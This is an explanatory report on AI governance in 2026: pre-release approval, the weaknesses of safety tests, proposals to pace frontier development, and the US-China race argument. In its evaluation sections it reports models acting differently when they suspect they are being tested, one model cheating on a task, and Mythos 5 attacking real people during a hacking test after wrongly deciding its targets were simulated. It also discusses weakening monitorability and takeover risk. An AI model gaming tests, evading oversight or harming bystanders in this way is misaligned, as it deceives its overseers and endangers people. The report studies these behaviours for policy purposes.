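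Conner is right about the practical effect. Even if OpenAI broke no law by cooperating and might have won if it had refused, few companies would risk weeks offline to find out. In one respect the companies are worse off than under a licensing law, where an applicant usually knows the standard and can appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", although its commentator agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

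### The danger of unpublished criteria

Without published criteria, outsiders can't distinguish a safety decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military use of its models and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's commentator suspects the June action was part of that dispute. Conner thinks the action may have been legitimate, but points out that an administration could also use its power to give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or to delay a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

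Officials can keep the test questions secret and still publish the standard, the deadline and the reasons for each decision. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and criminals would learn which abilities worry officials most. As of October, Conner writes, basic matters remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

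In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout praises the order for treating AI as a national security issue without requiring federal permission for every model. But he warns that classified tests could turn the review into a barrier that favors established companies or gives later administrations too much leverage over developers.

Congress could supply the missing criteria. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three December proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. When its sponsors introduced it in July, they wanted uniform national standards, with heavier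 duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Even if the law were clear, an open-weight developer might challenge a refusal to approve a release under the First Amendment, because American courts treat some computer code as speech and are hostile to rules that require permission before publication. Federal agencies also usually need a year or more to write detailed rules, and the tests in those rules may be out of date by then.

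### Whether the tests are good enough

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

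Tests of a model's aims have a different weakness. If a model causes no harm in 1,000 test runs, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that it would cause harm in fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar runs. That still allows up to about 3,000 harmful acts over a million tasks. This estimate holds only if the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found reasons to doubt this. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the runs in one pre-release test. In the worst case, only the other 4 percent would show how the model acts when it isn't thinking about tests. Only 40 of 1,000 harmless runs would then count, and the upper limit on the rate of harm would rise from 0.3 to about 7 percent. This is probably too pessimistic,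 because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior.

Some models do behave differently when told that their behavior is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was measuring the agent's behavior. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from one task, but a regulator that failed any model cheating more than 10 percent of the time would have passed or failed Fable 5.2 depending on one sentence in the instructions.

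Anthropic checks a model's words and internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company used this method to link such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

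A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI hacking test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as evidence of misalignment even if the model claims to think it is in a simulation.

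A failed test is therefore better evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety. This makes tests more useful for blocking a model than for certifying one, and it favors releasing models in stages, so that evaluators can compare test results with behavior in real use. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning, but AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any. For example, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

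Companies' own assessments have similar gaps. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and it lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests without evaluators noticing. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic also found a gap in its filter for dangerous chemistry and biology that it had missed for 11 months.

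Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment assessment for METR in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability will provide less reassurance as models become more capable, which is when a regulator would most need the tests.

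Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A regulator could demand all the evidence by law, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's reading of confidential material.

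The evidence is also open to interpretation. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to take control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. It is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test reflects a model's aims or only training to pass. Cotra therefore worries that people are discussing audits of companies before the science can support them. An approval law passed now would have to let evaluators replace its tests often, or it would lock in weak ones.

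Approval before release can also come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, before there is a finished model to approve, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 addresses this in a small way by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A stricter law could require companies to test a new model before giving it access to their own systems.

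The tests can also be dangerous. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it resumed most of its testing around October 1. If British law had required those tests before release, officials would have had to choose between delaying new models for weeks and approving them without the tests.

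## Limiting how fast AI capabilities advance

An evaluator who needs six weeks to test a model can keep up with a company that produces a better one every year, but if the company produced one every month, each model would be out of date before testing finished. Some researchers and executives therefore want what they call pacing, in addition to controls on the safety of each model. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them.

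A government could limit the pace of AI progress without setting safety standards, as Leicht points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Slower progress would give banks and hospitals time to fix the weaknesses that one generation of models can exploit before the next generation arrives. It would also help lawmakers, who may need longer to pass a bill than a company needs to replace its models. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back AI development "capability restraint" and treats it as a separate requirement from making AI safer and measuring its risks.

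### How much AI speeds up AI research

The main reason to limit how fast AI capabilities advance is recursive self-improvement. As a company hands more of its research to AI, its models may improve faster while its staff understand less about how the new ones work. Oversight could then weaken as the models become more dangerous.

AI is clearly getting better at the technical side of research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable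 Tasks* (2026).

METR also studied how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. If the acceleration compounded, superintelligence would arrive within a year, though Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation.

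METR's other tests suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgment that research requires. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and math, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when researchers choose a new research direction.

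These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to run it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for coding and experiments and 40 for deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, so research goes about twice as fast. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the 40 days of decisions would remain, limiting the speedup to 2.5 times. To speed up research further, AI would also have to make those decisions well and in less time.

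It is hard to say how soon that will happen. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic kept secret had several plausible interpretations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites evidence on both sides. Benchmarks run by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August, but Anthropic's models beat two human researchers on an open safety problem, improving performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for the humans.

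The case for pacing doesn't require AI to take over research completely. If progress has already doubled in speed, evaluators and lawmakers have half as long to respond to each advance.

### The calls to slow down

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to help develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. It seeks the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. When it appeared in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

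IFP found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but thinks the claims about danger and the value of pacing rest more on qualitative arguments. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, as saying the big companies were all jumping on the recursive self-improvement "hype train". Companies benefit if investors think they are close to a huge advance, which is a good reason to give more weight to METR's estimate than to the companies' own.

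In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed (which antitrust law makes difficult), and the United States would try to coordinate with China. He wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training.

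Without embedded evaluators, outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed down. The evaluators would check that the company kept its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that they monitor how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

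The law Amodei outlined in his November essay would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, limit the use of new models to build their successors, and hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. The bill that leaked that fall would have overridden parts of state law, but Amodei now wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

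Leicht sorts pacing rules into three types. Input limits restrict the resources for AI development, safety gates stop development until a company meets a standard, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

### Input limits

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives reasons to doubt that limiting the compute used to train each model would work, even though compute might seem the easiest input to limit. He writes that better methods have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level, the threshold in California's SB 53, would have missed them. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the models used, so a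 regulator without access to the company's records might not have noticed that the limit missed them.

But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. A rule could therefore limit the total compute a company uses for research into more capable AI, however little goes into any one model.

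Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sort the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't. An independent auditor would verify the company's published totals. The table shows how a company might divide its compute before and after a slowdown.

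| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of AI-driven progress, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. The estimate assumes companies could start within weeks of the proposal's publication in November. It also depends on when AI takes over research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree even about when software engineering will be fully automated, with median estimates ranging from 2027 to 2030. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, so governments would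 have to use the year to set up something more durable.

The cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research, so the amount can still grow. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent leaves a company with less than a quarter of its old research compute. But if the company doubled its chips every year, it would return to the old amount after slightly more than two years. In the meantime, progress would fall by less than three-quarters, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

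The company can recover part of the cost of the cut by selling the spare compute. In the example, it would have to find customers for 2.7 times as much compute, and would probably have to lower its prices.

A company could evade a cap on capabilities work by relabeling that work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work toward the cap than miss work that speeds AI up. They note that counting everything would be simplest but would prevent companies from using their remaining compute for safety research.

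AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes that companies set aside a minimum share of compute for safety research and publish the results. A company that disguised other research as safety work would pay for it and then give the results to its rivals. But companies might also keep their best code out of safety research to avoid revealing it. The proposal would also stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Otherwise, a friendly customer could use the compute meant for customers to produce training material and send it back.

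A company could also cheat by breaking a pacing rule on chips that nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule needs compute audits. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent could really be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

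### Safety gates

A safety gate can require approval before a model is released, but one meant to slow AI progress would also apply to training and to models that a company uses only internally. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside organizations estimate the chance that a company's work will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would then limit the average of their estimates, for example to 1 percent a month. If three companies each stayed at this limit for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent. The AI Futures Project considers such a high risk only because it uses an estimate of 75 percent for the risk if development continues at full speed.

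A safety gate has a clear advantage over a compute cap because it gives companies a reason to choose safer designs. Under a gate, a company that made its models easier to monitor could move faster, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies equally.

Pachocki has proposed gates that each company could adopt on its own, promising not to pass a certain level of ability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He would measure ability partly by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model with a loss of 2.3 per word, for example, is about as uncertain of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, since e^2.3 is about 10. At a loss of 1.6, the choice is among about five.

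Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes in the second stage of training, so a company could end the first stage at the agreed loss and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that gates may stop companies too late, like a driver who first tests the brakes at the edge of a cliff. They may also miss some dangers altogether, such as poor security that lets others steal a company's methods before it has built or released anything dangerous. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgment under strong pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on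 dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

Gates that rely on judgment are also easier to misuse politically. A company the government dislikes would find it hard to prove that an assessor had judged it unfairly, but easier to prove that an auditor had misreported how many chips it used.

### Speed limits and the 14-day wait

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. A company that develops a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer if necessary.

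A required wait between models would matter most if progress became very fast. Suppose the first generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each new one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the fifth generation arrives after about 23 months. If developers have to wait three months after finishing each generation before starting work on the next, the fifth arrives after about 35 months, and new generations always come at least three months apart.

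In practice, researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait, so the delay to their progress would be shorter than the wait itself. If a new model makes them only 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets them back a little over a day, and a 90-day wait about eight days. If it doubles their speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a waiting period, because it would delay progress only a little if they are right.

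Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of both lengths of wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
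|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small, an assumption Lifland calls generous. By the same method, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

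In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He writes that the inadequacy of the offer "very nearly makes me speechless", and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Investors apparently did not expect the experiment to hurt Anthropic much. According to Parekh, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

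A fourteen-day wait is therefore more useful as practice than as a way to slow AI progress, and Lifland values it partly for that reason. A longer wait would burden Anthropic more and could help rivals that did not wait, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

A legal waiting period would need auditors who could see what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the law covered only "significantly" better models, a company could release many small improvements and claim that none of them qualified. It could also say that a new model was working on safety, which Anthropic's own 14-day rule allows. The AI Futures Project suggests exceptions for safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to evade. It also suggests a longer wait of about nine months, so the public might be using a model before its developer could use it for research.

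elifland and romeo (2026) argue in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a compute cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. They think a combination would be best if politics allowed it.

### A full pause

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could pause AI development with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would not have to decide which research was about safety, because any training run would break the rule. Companies would still earn money from their existing models. They could also stockpile training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

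Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because making superintelligence safe may take many years. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be safe and beneficial, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. People also disagree about how long the United States can safely delay. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is encouraged by the country's ninefold advantage over China in AI compute.

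The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach systems people already use.

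In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would still have to distinguish dangerous self-improvement from ordinary development work. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human help.

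Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. One danger is a sudden jump in capabilities. If the supply of chips doubles every year, developers who restart after two years have four times as much compute. The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder".

Suppose developers would reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months without a pause. If they stop for 12 months and then work 50 percent faster, they need another 16 months and reach it after 28. The pause delays them by only four months, and evaluators have two-thirds as long to deal with the same progress. If developers worked twice as fast after the pause, they would reach the dangerous level in 24 months, as they would have without it.

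This calculation leaves out what people do during the pause. Twelve months spent on safety research and improving defenses could be valuable even if the dangerous models still arrived on the original date.

A compute cap could cause a jump too. If a company went from using 15 percent of its compute for research back to 66 percent overnight, its research compute would be 4.4 times as large. A government could limit the jump by raising the cap a few percentage points at a time, but if an international agreement collapsed, nobody would control how quickly companies increased their research compute.

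### Whether pacing would prevent a crackdown

Leicht expects American politicians to slow AI down eventually, whether or not anyone has worked out how. Without a better method, they might shut down a company or two, ban new models or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is forbidden. People who want AI to advance could therefore support pacing as protection against a crackdown close to nationalization. IFP has a similar fear and mentions proposals to ban AI data centers, which would also block useful applications.

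IFP proposes preparing now and slowing down only if necessary. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If companies did such research, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute into new products, safety research or defenses. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

It is hard to know whether pacing would satisfy politicians or lead them to want more control. Preparation could also make a crackdown easier. An official with audited records of every large computing job would know what to shut down, and one with authority over the cap could lower it from 15 to 5 percent without a new law. IFP tries to limit this danger by rejecting measures that would create powers likely to be misused. Congress could also write the cap into the law itself, which would make it harder to abuse but slower to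 correct.

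## The argument that slowing down hands the lead to China

An American compute cap or waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. Opponents of regulation therefore argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it and gain a lasting advantage. Leading Republicans made this argument repeatedly in September 2026, when Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

When a reporter asked President Trump on September 13 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day later he wrote that only China would welcome what he saw as a conspiracy against AI and data centers, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned that "there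 is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He added that companies should slow down if they want to. But a voluntary slowdown would reduce the American lead by as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

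The argument works only if whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a decisive advantage and China is trying to be first. The American lead must also be small enough to lose, and regulation must shrink it enough to matter. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country values every extra month of speed above any reduction in risk.

### How a short lead could become decisive

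In most technologies, the runner-up eventually catches up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but did not gain lasting control over its rival.

Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead in AI into a large one. If the first generation takes twelve months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a country with a six-month head start will have finished four generations 23 months after it begins, and its rival only one. The leader might then be able to disable the rival's computer networks or weapons before the rival could defend them. If every generation took twelve months, the rival would never be more than one generation behind.

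To exploit a six-month lead, the leader must have enough compute to keep accelerating, prevent the theft of its models and keep them under control. Control would be especially hard when progress is that fast, so haste is most dangerous in the scenario where the lead is most valuable.

Abiri doubts that a lead in AI would last, because AI is software and its abilities spread within months. If China could erase an American lead that quickly, the United States could presumably erase a Chinese one too. Supporters of racing therefore need a reason to think a lead of a few months would be decisive, and most of the politicians who make the argument don't give one.

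### Weighing a disaster against a Chinese victory

Even if being first is decisive, racing may not be worth the risk. Suppose AI development ends in a disaster, worth 0, an American victory, worth 1, or a Chinese victory, worth v. Let q be the chance of disaster and w the chance that China wins if there is no disaster. The expected value is

(1 − q)[(1 − w) + wv].

The table uses invented probabilities in which slowing down halves the chance of disaster but triples China's chance of winning.

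| Policy | Chance of disaster (q) | Chance China wins (w) | Expected value if v = 0.3 | Expected value if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 10% | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| Slowing | 10% | 30% | 0.711 | 0.765 |

Racing is better if v is below about 0.47, and slowing is better if v is higher. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than the other does.

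Bessent's remark suggests a v close to 0, which favors racing by 0.72 to 0.63. But if slowing raised China's chance of winning only to 15 percent, slowing would be worth 0.765 even if a Chinese victory were as bad as a disaster, which is more than the 0.72 for racing. A supporter of racing therefore also has to show that the United States would lose much of its lead by slowing.

Among other simplifications, this calculation assumes the same chance of disaster whoever wins. A reckless rival would strengthen the case for racing. For example, if a Chinese victory carried a 30 percent chance of disaster under either policy, racing would be better at v = 0.5, scoring 0.755 against 0.735 for slowing down.

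If American restraint instead led China to ease off, so that its chance of winning rose only to 20 percent, slowing would be at least as good as racing for any v from 0 to 1. The calculation counts an American victory at full value no matter who in America controls the AI, and it leaves out the risk that a country falling behind might attack or sabotage the leader.

### When both countries would be better off waiting

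China's decision may depend on what it expects the United States to do. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model both countries' choices about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster pace with less attention to safety. The first country to develop it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

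Suppose the rival is careful. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings the cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left side, the two countries are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does. For example, let A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, so the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows the American payoff for two levels of danger.

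| American choice | c = 1, China careful | c = 1, China accelerates | c = 2, China careful | c = 2, China accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Accelerate | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

When c is 1, the United States does better by accelerating, regardless of what China does. When c is 2, it has no reason to accelerate as long as China is careful, but it will accelerate if it expects China to. Even if both governments are convinced that AGI is dangerous, each therefore still needs evidence that the other is holding back.

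In this model, a country always accelerates if its rival does, because the full danger arises as soon as either accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Suppose the danger counted as 2 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do. If China accelerated, the United States would get 3.8 by staying careful and only 3 by accelerating too. It would then do best to be careful whatever China did.

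Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. In the meantime, each country earns C per round if both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If neither country responds to what the other did earlier, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

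With c = 1 and p = 0.9, the left side is about 0.02, so restraint lasts if it is even slightly more profitable than accelerating. At p = 0.5, the left side is 0.2, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon.

In practice, a country probably profits more by accelerating alone than when both are careful, since better models attract customers. Threats can still hold an agreement together. Suppose each country earns 1 per round if both are careful, 1.5 if it accelerates alone and 0.5 if both accelerate. Each promises to be careful and threatens to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. With c = 1 and p = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 16 and cheating about 11.5, so both keep it. But the threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

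The model also assumes that both governments see the same dangers and benefits, and that it is better to be first than second. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower might gain by learning from the leader's work. They also mention evidence that China is focusing more on spreading AI through its economy than on building the best models.

### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models are close behind American ones on tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported a record low of about 3 percent.

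These percentages are hard to interpret. Abiri cites an earlier fall from nine to two percent, but two percent is below the record low in China Daily, so the figures must come from different measures. The gap also shrinks as both countries' models approach a perfect score. Suppose the American model's score rises from 90 to 97 percent and the Chinese model's from 80 to 94. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, but the Chinese model still fails twice as often as the American one.

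A gap measured in months is more useful for judging a slowdown. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates the gap between the United States and China in cybersecurity. The American lead may be larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

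The American lead in chips is much larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. AI chips also need very fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

Smuggling memory would not close this gap. In a scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which gives it about as much as Nvidia. But Nvidia's chips would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's computing output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

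Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site's computing power equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

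Chinese companies can use more computing power than a single site provides, because they also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts their remote access to foreign data centers at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it predates the November 2026 US rule on remote access.

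China's main advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) think that building so many power plants could help China narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but it can't replace chips that China doesn't have. Comparing only electrical capacity therefore makes the countries look closer than they are. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026) estimate that American data centers of all kinds have 56 gigawatts of capacity and Chinese ones over 24, a ratio of less than 2.5 to 1.

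The United States has a small lead over China in published models and a large one in compute. Compute matters even when two countries' models are equally good, because the country with more of it can run more AI agents and more experiments. The lead in compute suggests that the United States could recover from a modest slowdown, though many politicians cite the narrow gap in models as a reason to hurry.

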